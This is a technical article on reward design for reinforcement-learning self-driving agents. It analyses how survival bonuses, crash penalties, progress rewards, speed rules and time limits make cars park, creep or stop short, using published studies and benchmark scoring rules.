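A crash penalty can teach a car to park even when it earns nothing for standing still. On the same endless road, with a progress reward of 0.05 per step, a crash penalty of 10, a discount factor of 0.99 and no survival bonus, a parked car earns zero. Early in training, a car that crashes once in 50 steps has an average return of about −5, so it does better by parking. A car that crashes once in 200 steps averages zero, the same as parking, and one that never crashes earns 5.

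Crash penalties give the driver less reason to park as it improves, and eventually none, but a learner stuck at the local optimum of standing still may never improve enough for that to happen.

On the endless road, a survival bonus has exactly the same effect as a larger crash penalty. As shown earlier, a bonus of 0.1 with a penalty of 10 puts the same limit on the crash hazard as a penalty of 19.9 with no bonus. Every policy earns exactly 10 points more with the bonus, so the two rewards rank all policies identically, and nobody could tell from the best policy which reward had produced it.

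The two rewards can favor different behavior when the route has a destination. Suppose arriving earns 5 points and ends the episode. One step from the end, a perfect driver under the penalty-only reward gets 5.05 points for finishing and none for stopping. With the survival bonus, it gets 5.15 for finishing and 10 for stopping. The table shows the best policy for three drivers at the start of a long route with no time limit.

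| Driver | Penalty 19.9, no bonus | Penalty 10, bonus 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes once in 100 steps | Parks | Parks |
| Crashes once in 1,000 steps | Drives and arrives | Drives, then stops just short |
| Never crashes | Drives and arrives | Drives, then stops just short |

Penalties can also make a car stand still even when it loses points for doing so. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) builds its reward entirely from penalties for danger, missing the desired speed, and unnecessary lane changes and accelerations. A stationary car loses points at every step for missing the desired speed, but a moving one may lose more for danger. The paper warns that if the weight on speed is too small, the car drives very slowly or does not move at all.

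### Crashing halfway compared with never leaving

How often do published rewards make parking too attractive? Knox and colleagues examined ten publications closely and tried to work out three returns for each: for a car that never leaves its parking place, for one that drives well until it crashes halfway, and for one that arrives. They managed this for nine. (The tenth was the circular highway of Huegle and colleagues, where collisions appear impossible.)

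They assumed that any reasonable group of people would rather leave a car parked than send it into a certain crash. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score than staying parked. The table shows four of the nine, including those for a roundabout task by Jianyu Chen and colleagues (2019) and an intersection task by Isele and colleagues (2018).

| Reward | Never leaves | Crashes halfway | Arrives |
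|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues, CARLA | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues, CARLA | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Chen and colleagues, roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Isele and colleagues, intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |

These returns assume particular speeds and route lengths, and they omit discounting. In the first row, each metre of progress earns 1 point, while a total wreck subtracts 0.00002 points for damage, as Knox and colleagues score it, and 2 for leaving the lane. Discounting would favour the crash even more in that row, because the progress comes before the penalties.

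Of the nine rewards, only that of Toromanoff and colleagues gives the parked car a positive return. Four give it zero and four give it a negative return. So among these rewards, published between 2017 and 2020, the more common fault was to value a parked car too little, which is the opposite of what a survival bonus does.

A survival bonus could have repaired some of these rewards. In the first row, the time limit on a one-kilometre route is 360 seconds, or 3,600 steps. If the car drives at 60 kilometres per hour, a bonus between about 0.15 and 0.33 per step makes arriving score higher than parking, and parking higher than crashing. Above 0.33, parking scores highest. A crash penalty of a little over 501 points would also produce the right order, and no increase in that penalty could put parking above a safe arrival.

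Published rewards are probably a biased sample, though. The designers of eight reviewed rewards all told Knox and colleagues that they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A designer would easily notice a car that never moved and would likely have lowered the crash penalty before publishing. A crash penalty that is too low is harder to notice by watching the car.

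### How safe a driver must be before driving scores higher

The two rewards that ranked parking above the crash might still have tolerated too many crashes. To check, Knox and colleagues calculated the success rate at which driving and parking score the same. If p is the chance of arriving and every failure is a halfway crash, the two are equal when

return of parking = p × return of arriving + (1 − p) × return of crashing halfway

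The intersection task is a clean example. The agent loses 0.01 points per step of 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a crash, and it gains 1 point for getting across. A crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and the time limit is 20 seconds, or 100 steps. Parking therefore earns −1, arriving earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and crashing after ten steps earns −10.1. Solving for p gives

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

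A car that crashes in one crossing out of seven should therefore drive. At the break-even rate, a car completes about 5.06 crossings per crash, plus half a crossing before the crash itself. With crossings of about 20 metres, that is one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

The strictest of the nine rewards, from LeTS-Drive, breaks even at one collision every 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues compared the rewards' break-even points with estimated crash rates for American drivers, including a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, whom they assumed to crash 37 times as often as a sober one. Even the LeTS-Drive reward favours driving at 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate.

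The comparison is rough because the human figures include only collisions reported to the police and cover ordinary journeys, whereas an intersection task consists entirely of the dangerous part of a journey. But even a hundredfold error would not change the result.

The same test also shows how a penalty and a bonus differ. In the next table, one number in the intersection reward changes at a time, and the other assumptions stay the same.

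| Version of the intersection reward | Parks | Arrives | Crashes halfway | Distance per collision at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | 0.8 | −10.1 | 0.11 km |
| Crash penalty raised to 100 | −1 | 0.8 | −100.1 | 1.11 km |
| +0.01 per step instead of −0.01 | 1 | 1.2 | −9.9 | 1.10 km |
| +0.02 per step instead of −0.01 | 2 | 1.4 | −9.8 | None: parking beats a perfect driver |

Multiplying the crash penalty by ten makes the reward almost as strict as replacing a tiny time penalty with a tiny survival bonus. Doubling the bonus after that makes parking the best policy for every driver, while doubling the crash penalty only requires about twice the distance between crashes for driving to beat parking.

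### Penalties that trap a learner

The LeTS-Drive comparison implies that the drunk teenager crashes about once in 2,000 kilometres. The crash penalty in the intersection reward would have to rise from 10 points to about 180,000 to be that strict. A beginner that crashed in half its attempts would then average about −90,000 per attempt, compared with −1 for parking.

Knox and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to judging rewards by human safety standards, which is that a large crash penalty may stop the car from driving. The algorithm may correctly learn that its current policy is too dangerous, and the car then stays at a standstill. On this view, leniency towards crashes is a necessary compromise that lets the agent gather experience.

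They reply that the designer can get the car moving in other ways. Training can begin from a policy that already drives reasonably well, perhaps one learned from human drivers. Or the designer can choose the final crash penalty, start training with a much smaller one, and raise it to the chosen level as the driving improves. The smaller penalty is then a temporary aid to learning, and the best policy under the final reward is still the intended one.

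The inequality for the endless road limits how fast the penalty can rise. Without a survival bonus, driving beats parking as long as the penalty is below g / h, the progress reward divided by the crash hazard.

| Crash hazard | Largest penalty at which driving still pays, with g = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 steps | 2.5 |
| 1 in 200 steps | 10 |
| 1 in 2,000 steps | 100 |

If the penalty rises faster than the car's driving improves, the car again has an incentive to park, where it stops improving. A designer could guard against this by tying each penalty increase to the measured crash rate instead of a fixed training schedule.

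Knox and colleagues did not test a rising penalty, but later systems have used the idea. In *CORAL*, Saleem and Kim (2026) describe an earlier CARLA system, CuRLA, that adds its collision penalty partway through training. Over five stages, their own system lengthens the routes, tightens the rules, and shifts the weights of its reward from progress towards safety and traffic rules.

In the final stage, the CORAL agent reached the goal in all 20 test episodes. Success fell to 55 per cent when both the staged routes and the staged weights were removed, and removing either one alone also lowered it. These results support scheduling in general more than they support a rising crash penalty, because the staged weights apply to the rewards for each step, while crashes carry a separate one-time reward. Saleem and Kim also found that removing the obstacle sensor's readings caused no measurable loss,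 so the test can't have depended much on avoiding obstacles.

Jaeger and colleagues instead gave CaRL a small collision penalty, so most of the deterrent is the route reward that the car can no longer collect after a crash. This loss grows without a schedule as the car learns to drive. Early in training, the car would probably have covered little more of the route anyway, so it loses little reward by crashing. Once it drives well, it loses most of the reward that remains.

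On the endless road with a progress reward of 0.05 and no penalty, a driver with a hazard of 1 in 50 loses about 1.7 points of future reward by crashing, and a near-perfect driver loses almost 5. Driving always earns more reward than parking. But the deterrent to crashing cannot exceed the value of future progress, which at a discount factor of 0.99 covers only about the next ten seconds.

None of these remedies would help when the survival bonus makes arriving earn less total reward than idling. A car that already drove very well at the start of training would sooner learn to stop short of its destination.

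### A reward made only of penalties

Stalling caused by crash penalties fades as the agent gets better at driving only if the agent is also rewarded for driving. The reward function in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022) doesn't include a reward for driving. The agent loses up to 1 point per step when it comes within a metre of another vehicle, and up to 2 when it nears or crosses the edge of the road. The highest possible reward in any step is zero, so even a perfect driver can't score higher than a car that stays parked in a safe spot.

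Jaeger and colleagues credit imitation and log-replay traffic with keeping this car moving. Lu and colleagues also trained agents without imitation, which partly tests that explanation. Those agents still covered between 71 and 78 per cent of the human driver's distance, depending on the training scenes, so imitation can't have kept them moving. In one example, such an agent slows down in an intersection and a replayed car hits it from behind. Collisions like this would teach an agent to keep going.

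Replayed traffic may not be the full explanation either. The discount factor was 0.92, and the recordings have 15 frames per second. If the simulator used the same step, a collision two seconds away counted for only about 8 per cent of its full penalty, so an agent with no car close behind had little reason to avoid stopping. It also had little reason to stop, since moving and standing still both earn zero on a clear road. A car that begins a ten-second scene at speed may therefore keep moving.

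The replay effect also distorts the measure of safety. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of the agent trained with both imitation and rewards. In 15 of them, a replayed vehicle hit the agent's car because the car had departed from the recording. The same happened in 6 of 40 failures of an agent trained by imitation in a simulator. When they added a small reward for progress, the agent drove noticeably farther with little loss of safety.

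A simulator can also make parking impossible. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, trained one highway-env policy only to avoid collisions, but the car could not drop below 20 metres per second. Experiments like these do not show that a penalty-only reward prevents stalling, because the car either could not stop or was in traffic where stopping risked a penalty.

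### Standoffs and unfamiliar turns

Some cars stop for reasons that have little to do with bonuses or penalties. Sisask and colleagues trained self-play agents on the map of Tartu and tested them on CARLA routes, where 17 per cent of the scenarios ended with the car blocked.

In one case, the agent pulls out to pass a vehicle while another car approaches from the opposite direction. Both brake in time to avoid a crash, but then neither gives way. During training, most of the surrounding cars were copies of the agent, so they could learn to resolve these standoffs together. CARLA's cars are controlled by a separate program that doesn't coordinate with the agent.

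In the other case, the agent stops in the middle of a tight turn even though it has room to finish. Sisask and colleagues suspect that such turns were too different from the roads in training, since they did not train the agent on CARLA's maps.

The reward alone is unlikely to explain these stops. The reward for standing still was at most about 5 per cent of the reward for driving, as calculated earlier. The researchers also trained two kinds of neural network with the same reward, and one had between two and four times as many blockages as the other on each of three CARLA benchmarks. They based their reward on that of Gigaflow, which had no blockages but was trained on CARLA maps and used a much larger network.

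The crash penalty may still have contributed. In the tests, the researchers set every reward coefficient, including the one for collisions, to its highest training value, which might have made the agent less likely to edge forward in a standoff. Because the agent receives the coefficients as inputs, the researchers could lower the collision coefficient and repeat the same scenes without retraining. If the standoffs persisted, the penalty would be a poor explanation.

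### Tests that separate the causes

The table lists the predicted behavior of a stalling car under each cause. These predictions apply if, in the original task, the reward stops when the car arrives, and if the researchers retrain the agent after each change.

| Change to the task | If a survival bonus is the cause | If a crash penalty is the cause | If standoffs or unfamiliar roads are the cause |
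|---|---|---|---|
| Train and test on an empty road | The car still delays its arrival | The car drives once it can steer | Standoffs vanish; stops in unfamiliar turns remain |
| Remove the bonus | The car drives and arrives | No change | No change |
| Lower the crash penalty | Little change if the bonus is large | The car starts driving earlier in training | Little change, or fewer standoffs |
| Let pay continue after arrival | The car stops delaying its arrival | No change | No change |
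| Lengthen the time limit | The car delays for longer | No change | The car stays blocked for longer |

An empty road can test whether a crash penalty is causing an agent to stall, because it removes most of the danger. The car can still run off the road, so an agent that hasn't learned to steer may stall there too, and training has to last long enough for it to learn. If an agent that drives competently still waits outside its destination when there are no other cars, a crash penalty can't be the reason.

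The obvious experiments are to remove the bonus and to lower the penalty, but either can get the same car moving. On the endless road with a bonus of 0.1, a penalty of 10 and a crash once in 300 steps, each crash loses the car 19.9 points in total, and driving is worthwhile only if that loss is below 15. Removing the bonus reduces the loss to 10, and halving the penalty reduces it to 14.9. Since both changes work, a researcher who tried only one would attribute the stalling to whichever term they had changed.

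Continuing the survival bonus after arrival avoids this problem because it leaves both the bonus and the crash penalty unchanged. In Knox and Stone's maze experiment, agents stopped avoiding the goal after this change. Some driving simulators already do something similar. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), an agent that reaches its goal restarts from its initial position in a copy of the scene without other traffic. This setup could test the change if the learner counts rewards after the restart as part of the same return. Continuing the bonus would not help a car that parks at the start because driving is too dangerous, since the bonus still increases the reward lost in a crash.

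The time-limit test depends on how the learner treats future rewards. Without discounting, doubling the 300-second limit in the opening example raises the parked car's return from 300 to 600 points, whereas a car with no bonus earns zero for parking under either limit. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, rewards from the extra time are discounted to almost nothing. If the learner bootstraps at the limit, changing the limit may have no effect even when a survival bonus causes the stalling. If the reward subtracts points for time, as in the intersection task, a longer limit makes parking worse. Raising the limit from 20 to 60 seconds increases the parked car's loss from 1 point to 3.

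## Progress rewards and minimum-speed rules

A designer who finds that a survival bonus makes a car stand still can remove the bonus. This is harder when the reward for standing still comes from a lane-keeping term or a reward rescaling that serves another purpose, or when the bonus helps the agent learn. The designer can then discourage idling by adding a reward for progress or arrival, a penalty for low speed or for every step, or a minimum speed.

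### Paying for distance

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a real two-seat electric car, a Renault Twizy, to follow a 250-metre stretch of road. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took over. Speed summed over time is distance, so the undiscounted return is the distance the car covers before the safety driver takes over.

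A parked car earns nothing under this reward, and a mistake loses the car only the distance it could still have covered. Even a clumsy drive therefore scores at least as well as parking. But the reward doesn't depend on where the car goes. Kendall and colleagues note that an agent might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, to cover more distance.

Asperti and Del Brutto (2022) used the same idea in *MicroRacer*, a small racing simulator for students. It rewards only speed and penalizes the car for leaving the track or driving too slowly. Without the penalty for slowness, an agent early in training would have a reason to park, because parking avoids the penalty for leaving the track.

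How large does a distance reward have to be if the car also collects a survival bonus? Suppose the car earns w points per metre and covers D metres per crash on average. With crash penalty C and bonus b, the inequality for the endless road becomes

w × D > C + gamma × b / (1 − gamma)

The left side is the progress reward the car collects between crashes, and the right side is what it loses in each crash. With a penalty of 10, a bonus of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.99, the loss is 19.9 points. A car that crashes once per kilometre therefore needs a progress reward of about 0.02 points per metre to offset that loss.

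### CaRL's route reward in CARLA

According to Jaeger and colleagues, simple rewards such as forward speed had worked only in places without other road users. In traffic, they gave the agent too little guidance. CaRL's reward for CARLA is almost as simple, but it pays for distance along a given route:

reward = percentage of the route covered in this step × penalty factors − T

T is 1 if the car hits something or runs a red light, and 0 otherwise. Both events end the episode, as do leaving the road, running a stop sign and straying more than 30 metres from the route. Each penalty factor is 1 while the car drives properly and falls as follows:

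- to 0 on the pavement or in an oncoming lane;
- steadily to 0 between the lane centre and the lane marking, outside intersections;
- steadily to 0 as the car exceeds the speed limit by up to 8 km/h;
- to 0.5 if a one-second forecast predicts a collision;
- to between 1 and 0.5 for harsh driving, depending on how many of six comfort limits the car exceeds.

The comfort factor never reaches zero because an agent early in training can't avoid jerky driving, and a factor of zero would leave it with no reward to learn from.

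Jaeger and colleagues limited the total reward to 100 points so that the agent could not collect endless reward by waiting at a green light. A waiting car earns nothing, and discounting reduces the value of later rewards. At ten steps per second, a 20-second wait cuts the discounted value of the rest of the route to 13 per cent of what it would be without the wait.

A finite total reward doesn't prevent idling on its own, though. CaRL's nuPlan reward also adds up to 100, but a parked car collects 60 of those points. The CARLA version gives nothing for waiting because the car earns points for each stretch of the route only once, and only by driving it.

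The car still has a reason to stop at a red light. If it waits, it keeps the discounted value of the remaining route, while running the light ends the episode and subtracts a point. The reward therefore doesn't need to give points for lawful waiting, although Roach's does.

Waiting can raise the return in one minor case. In CARLA, the penalty factor for a predicted collision lasts 500 steps, so a car could stand still until it expires and then earn full reward for the rest of the route. With gamma at 0.99, this helps only if both the penalty and the remaining drive would last less than about 7 seconds. The policy can't easily exploit this, because only the network that predicts returns receives the remaining penalty time.

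Training routes are a kilometre long, so ten metres of faultless driving earn 1 point, which offsets the penalty for one collision. A beginner therefore only has to cover more than ten metres per collision for driving to score higher than parking. Adding a survival bonus of 0.1 per step would raise that distance to 109 metres, by the formula above.

This leniency has the drawback that Knox and colleagues criticised in other rewards: a car that crashes halfway scores higher than a parked one.

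CaRL learned to drive fairly well. After 10 million training steps, it had a driving score of 31 and completed 63 per cent of its routes on average. Jaeger and colleagues then trained it for 300 million steps with a mini-batch of 16,384, which took a week on one server with eight GPUs. The score rose to 64 and route completion to 82 per cent. Their reproduction of Roach scored 22.

The agent's two main failures, neither of which involves idling, were missing motorway exits and being in the way when another car ran a red light. The comparison with Roach doesn't show how much the reward contributed, because Roach trained for only 10 million steps and had a narrower view of the road. The earlier batch-size experiment is better evidence of the reward's effect. The larger run shows that an agent can keep improving for 300 million steps without being rewarded for standing still when it should.

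### Paying only moving cars, or charging stationary ones

A designer can keep a survival bonus but subtract a charge c from every step in which the car stands still. On the endless road, driving is then better than standing still if

g + c > h × (C + gamma × (b − c) / (1 − gamma))

A penalty for standing still discourages idling in two ways. It increases what the car gains by driving instead of standing still, and it lowers the value of standing still, which the car loses if it crashes. Giving the bonus only above a set speed has the same effect on a parked car as a penalty equal to the whole bonus. The table compares these changes with a flat penalty on every step, again with g = 0.05, b = 0.1, C = 10 and gamma = 0.99.

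| Change to the reward | Standing still earns, per step | Hazard below which driving pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1 in 398 steps |
| Charge of 0.033 for standing still | 0.067 | 1 in 200 steps |
| Charge of 0.05 for standing still | 0.05 | 1 in 150 steps |
| Bonus only while moving | 0 | 1 in 67 steps |
| Flat cost of 0.1 on every step | 0 | 1 in 200 steps |
| Flat cost of 0.2 on every step | −0.1 | 1 in 2 steps |

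Without a bonus, driving is better than parking only if the car crashes less than once in 200 steps. Penalizing parked cars by a third of the bonus is enough to restore that limit. Giving the bonus only to moving cars raises the limit above its original level, so a driver that crashes once in 100 steps, which would have parked with no bonus, should now drive.

Sisask and colleagues use such a speed condition for one small term of their Tartu reward, which a car earns only at 2.5 metres per second or more. This condition can stop a car from idling, but the car may still drive too slowly, because 2.5 metres per second is only 9 km/h. In the earlier creeping example, which had a larger bonus of 1 per step, the best speed was 4.5 metres per second. If the designer gives that bonus only at 10 metres per second or more, the car's best speed becomes the threshold itself, with a return of about 99,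 compared with 92 at 15 metres per second.

*SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulator that trains many cars at once on recorded road layouts, penalizes low speed instead. To discourage the policy from learning to stop and wait, it deducts 0.05 points from a car at every step the car moves slower than 1 metre per second.

The penalty doesn't cancel all the reward for standing still. A second term gives a car up to 0.08 points per step for being centred in its lane and pointing along it, whether or not it moves. A perfectly placed stationary car therefore gains a net 0.03 points per step, not counting the separate penalties for being on a collision course. If the car points straight along the lane, its net reward stays positive until it is about 1.2 metres off centre.

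A parked car earns 45 points over a full episode of 1,500 steps, the same as the reward for reaching the goal. Parking is still a poor policy because progress earns 2 points per metre. At 10 metres per second and 30 steps per second, a well-placed car earns about 0.75 points per step, 25 times as much as a parked one. Moving away from the goal along the lane counts as negative progress, so the car can't easily earn the same reward by circling the block instead of driving to the goal.

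The penalty for waiting applies whatever the reason, so a car that gives way at a junction loses as many points as one that idles on an empty road. One second of waiting subtracts 1.3 discounted points, and a collision subtracts 6. None of the ten reward terms concerns traffic lights, so the agent never has to weigh this penalty against one for running a red light.

Discounting penalises waiting more than the charge does. With gamma at 0.99 and 30 steps per second, each second of delay reduces the value of future rewards by 26 per cent. A car with a discounted return of 45 points beyond the junction loses almost 12 by waiting one second, nine times the charge. Raising the discount factor would therefore do more than removing the charge to make this agent give way patiently.

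Zhu and colleagues report that 80.1 per cent of 624 cars reached their goals on unfamiliar layouts and 4.6 per cent were in collisions. They don't report how many of the others stood still or how an agent trained without the charge behaves, so these results don't show whether the charge prevented idling.

Gigaflow, by contrast, exempts stationary cars from its time penalty. A compromise would penalize only unnecessary stops, but a program would have to decide which stops are necessary. Its mistakes would distort the reward, just as false detections distorted Roach's target speed.

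Progress rewards can also lead an agent to avoid waiting when the law requires it. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 cases in which one of their agents ran a red light in CARLA. In about 16 per cent of them, the agent had swerved into the oncoming lane to get round the stop line. During training it lost points only for crossing that line, which didn't extend across the other lane. A ten-second wait would have reduced its reward for moving by just 0.025 points but delayed about two waypoints worth 0.5 points together, so the waypoints were probably its main incentive not to wait.

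### A flat cost per step

Subtracting the same amount at every step is the most exact way to cancel a constant bonus. The two sum to zero in every state and however the episode ends, so the reward is the same as if neither existed, and the car has no reason to delay its arrival.

The racing game CarRacing-v0, which Asperti and Del Brutto describe, deducts 0.1 points per frame and gives no survival bonus. It divides 1,000 points among the tiles of the track, which the car collects by driving over them. A car that visits every tile in 1,000 frames scores 900, the level at which the game counts as solved. Slower laps score lower, and a parked car only loses points. In their description, an episode ends when the car has visited every tile, so the car can't crash to end the penalty early.

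In a task where a crash ends the episode, too large a cost is dangerous. Let n be the amount by which the cost exceeds the bonus. Standing still forever then loses n / (1 − gamma), and crashing at once is better if

C < gamma × n / (1 − gamma)

With a crash penalty of 10 and a gamma of 0.99, that happens once n exceeds about 0.101. A cost of 0.1 exactly cancels the bonus in the example, but at a cost of 0.21, a car stuck behind an obstacle scores better by ramming it than by waiting. The margin is narrow because the cost accumulates over about 100 steps, whereas the crash penalty applies once. The same problem is developing in the table's last row, where the cost is 0.2 and even a driver that crashes every third step does better by driving on than by standing still.

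A flat penalty also works badly when the reward for standing still varies from place to place. Subtracting 1 point per step everywhere would cancel Roach's reward for standing at a red light, but a car stranded on the open road would then lose 1 point per step, for a total of 100. A crash at 6 metres per second loses only 7 points, so the agent would quickly learn to crash.

### Minimum speeds built into the controls

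Designers can set a minimum speed instead of changing the reward. The highway-env experiment by Huang and colleagues had a minimum of 20 metres per second. One of their two basic policies needed such a limit because its reward consisted only of a penalty of 1 for a collision.

A minimum-speed rule hides the incentive to idle without removing it. The car still gains nothing by going faster than the minimum, so if slower driving is safer, its best speed is the lowest the rule allows.

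A policy's behaviour can depend heavily on the maximum speed. Huang and colleagues trained a second policy that also earned a reward for speed, with a maximum of 30 metres per second. It averaged 29.0 metres per second and lasted 33.6 of the 40 seconds before crashing or running out of time. When they raised the maximum to 50 without retraining, its average speed rose to 36.0 and its drives lasted only 13.3 seconds. The unfamiliar speeds were partly responsible for the shorter drives, but the limit had clearly been restraining the car. Researchers could similarly test the lower limit by letting the agent stop and retraining it.

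A minimum speed is realistic on a motorway but would be impossible in a city, where the car has to stop at lights and for pedestrians.

### A reward for arriving

If the episode ends when the car arrives, the arrival reward has to make up for the future survival bonus the car gives up. In the earlier example, that took 9.85 points.

An arrival reward works much less well without a progress reward. Take a 400-step trip with a survival bonus of 0.1 per step, a crash penalty of 10 and no progress reward. A driver that never crashes should set off if the arrival reward is above 10, but one that crashes once in 1,000 steps needs an arrival reward of about 160. For the second driver, discounting and the chance of a crash reduce the arrival reward to 1.2 per cent of its full value at the start of the trip, and each step of driving brings a small expected loss compared with idling. With a progress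 reward of 0.05 per step, that driver should set off whatever the arrival reward.

An arrival reward works best for an agent that already drives well but has begun to stop short of its destination, because an agent early in training never arrives and so never receives the reward.

In the rebuilt version of Think2Drive by Jaeger and colleagues, the arrival reward is small compared with the other terms. The car receives 1 point for reaching the end of its route, while driving at the target speed on a road with a limit of 50 km/h earns about 2.1 points per decision for speed and distance combined. Jaeger and colleagues treat arrival as a truncation, so a learner that bootstraps still counts the reward it would have earned by driving on. If arrival were a termination, the car would gain 1 point by finishing the route but lose about 200 discounted points, at gamma 0.99.

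Without discounting, raising the arrival reward never makes the car hurry, as the earlier deadline example showed. Too large a reward can also make the crash penalty too small by comparison to discourage risky driving. If a car gets 1,000 points for arriving and loses 10 for a crash, it will score higher on average by taking a shortcut that raises its chance of arriving even slightly, no matter how rough the driving is.

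### A slow driver with a perfect safety record

These remedies are of little use unless researchers can tell whether the car still dawdles, and collision rates don't measure that. In *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yurtsever and Redmill (2025) tested two agents in highway-env. Each started behind one slow vehicle, with another blocking the next lane, and had to find a way past. The target speed was 15 metres per second. The speed reward was zero up to 5 metres per second and rose to 1 at the target, and stopping counted as an accident.

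The first agent chose steering and acceleration directly. The second had an upper level that picked a lane and a speed, and a lower level that carried out the choice. The table gives their averages over 300 test drives of 25 steps. The last row adds a hypothetical survival bonus of 1 point per step.

| | One-level agent | Two-level agent |
|---|---|---|
| Drives with an accident | 0% | 2.33% |
| Drives in which it got past | 0% | 97.67% |
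| Average speed | 10.29 m/s | 13.42 m/s |
| Return | 3.32 | 13.20 |
| Return with the bonus | 28.3 | 38.2 at most |

The agent that never overtook is better if judged by accident rate alone. The original return correctly ranks this slow car below the other agent, because it earns only a quarter as much. With the bonus, it earns about three quarters as much, so someone watching the return rise during training could easily mistake the slow driver for one that is almost fully trained.

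The one-level agent also shows that a progress reward can leave a car stuck at a local optimum. To escape it, the agent first had to brake, which reduced its reward, and then change lanes twice. Zhang, Yurtsever and Redmill made the agent try more random actions early in training, but this had almost no effect.

Their discount factor of 0.8 may have contributed. By their formula, following at 10.29 metres per second has a return of about 0.8, and driving at the target speed has a return of about 4.8. If the manoeuvre earned nothing for eight steps, discounting would cancel the gain. During training, the other agent's upper level chose a new goal only after reaching the last one, so it made fewer decisions between braking and reaching the open road, and the later reward was probably discounted less.

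### How benchmarks score progress

CARLA's driving score starts from route completion, so a car that never moves scores zero. Route completion doesn't depend on how long the car takes, so CARLA penalizes slow driving separately. Under the *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the simulator compares the car's speed with that of nearby vehicles and applies a penalty each time the car completes a quarter of the route. The penalty depends on the difference in speed and at worst multiplies the score by 0.7, so a car that is far too slow in all four quarters keeps 24 per cent of its score.

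This rule penalizes creeping but not idling. A car that parks before the end of the first quarter never reaches the point where the penalty applies, so its idling shows up only as low route completion.

Drivers can rank differently on the two measures. PDM-Lite, the rule-based program, completes all its routes in the test by Jaeger and colleagues and has a driving score of 73 to CaRL's 64. But it averages only 12.5 km/h to CaRL's 16.4 and has more than four times as many minimum-speed infractions. The researchers suggest that PDM-Lite's low speed may help it avoid collisions. CaRL's missed turns lower its route completion, so a reader looking only at that number might wrongly suspect it of idling.

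A scoring rule can itself reward stopping. The organisers of the CARLA leaderboard found that participants could raise their scores by stopping partway through the route, because each infraction multiplied the whole score by a number below 1. Driving further increased route completion, but any new infraction would also reduce the credit for distance already covered.

Figures from Jaeger and colleagues show how strong this incentive could be. They estimate that a program which handles 84 per cent of dangerous situations would commit about 14 infractions on a ten-kilometre route, and they multiply the score by a typical factor of 0.65 for each infraction. If the infractions are evenly spaced, the program would score 0.24 out of 100 for finishing the route and 9.3 for parking a seventh of the way along, just before the second infraction.

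The organisers replaced the exponential penalty with a linear one to remove the advantage. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* keeps the minimum-speed rule, with a coefficient of up to 0.4.

nuPlan's 20 per cent rule keeps a parked car from scoring 69 points for safety, speed-limit compliance and comfort, but it does nothing more above that threshold. A car that covers just over 20 per cent of the human driver's distance, and is otherwise faultless, scores 75. That is almost as much as PlanTF's 76.1 in reactive traffic, although PlanTF covers 77 per cent of the distance. nuPlan's score therefore exposes a parked car but not a creeping one, and readers have to look at the progress figure as well.

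PLUTO's results show why the rule is useful. Judged by at-fault collisions alone, PLUTO without its rule-based correction step did slightly better in reactive traffic than in replayed traffic, with a collision score of 96.7 instead of 95.8. But the share of scenes in which it failed the 20 per cent test rose from 1.4 to 12.3 per cent, and its overall score fell from 88.7 to 78.0.

NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned paths, has no such rule for progress. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes both versions of the NAVSIM score as penalties for faults such as collisions, multiplied by a weighted average that includes progress and comfort. In the first version, progress makes up 5/12 of the weight in that average, so a safe and comfortable plan that earned nothing for progress could still score 58 out of 100.

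## Time limits and rules that end an episode when a car stops

A designer can also end the episode when an idling car runs out of time, without changing the reward at each step as the remedies above do. Most driving set-ups have either a time limit on the whole drive or a timer that runs while the car is stopped. The effect of either one on idling depends on how many steps it allows and on how the learning algorithm estimates reward after the cutoff.

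### What the clock does to the idle return

On the endless road with a survival bonus of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a car that never moves has an idle return of 10. Suppose a clock now stops it after T steps. If the learner treats this as a termination, the idle return falls to

b × (1 − gamma^T) / (1 − gamma)

If the time limit only truncates the episode and the learner bootstraps, the idle return is again 10 for any T, because the learner values the parked car as if it received rewards forever. A designer can also treat running out of time as a failure and subtract a penalty F, which lowers the terminated return by a further gamma^T × F.

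| Clock, at ten steps per second | Termination | Truncation with bootstrapping | Failure with a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 6.3 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 30 seconds | 9.5 | 10 | 9.0 |
| 90 seconds | 10.0 | 10 | 10.0 |

A short limit on standing still can make driving better than parking without any added penalty. The driver that crashes once in 300 steps has a return of about 8.8, so it should park if parking has a return of 10. A timer that terminates the episode after ten seconds of standing still reduces the return from parking to 6.3 and leaves the return from driving unchanged. For this driver, any terminating timer shorter than about 21 seconds makes driving the better choice, but a timer that truncates the episode does not, however short it is.

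LeTS-Drive handles its time limit in a less common way, according to Knox and colleagues. It stops any drive that reaches 120 seconds and uses no data from it to update the estimates of future reward, which makes those estimates somewhat optimistic. The reward subtracts 0.1 points per step, so a car that stands still for the full 120 seconds loses 120 points, but the updates leave out that loss.

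Knox and colleagues rarely knew how the publications they examined treated time limits. They suspect that most limits exist only to make training feasible, and that the learners correctly avoid treating them as terminations. If so, most of those limits did not make standing still less attractive.

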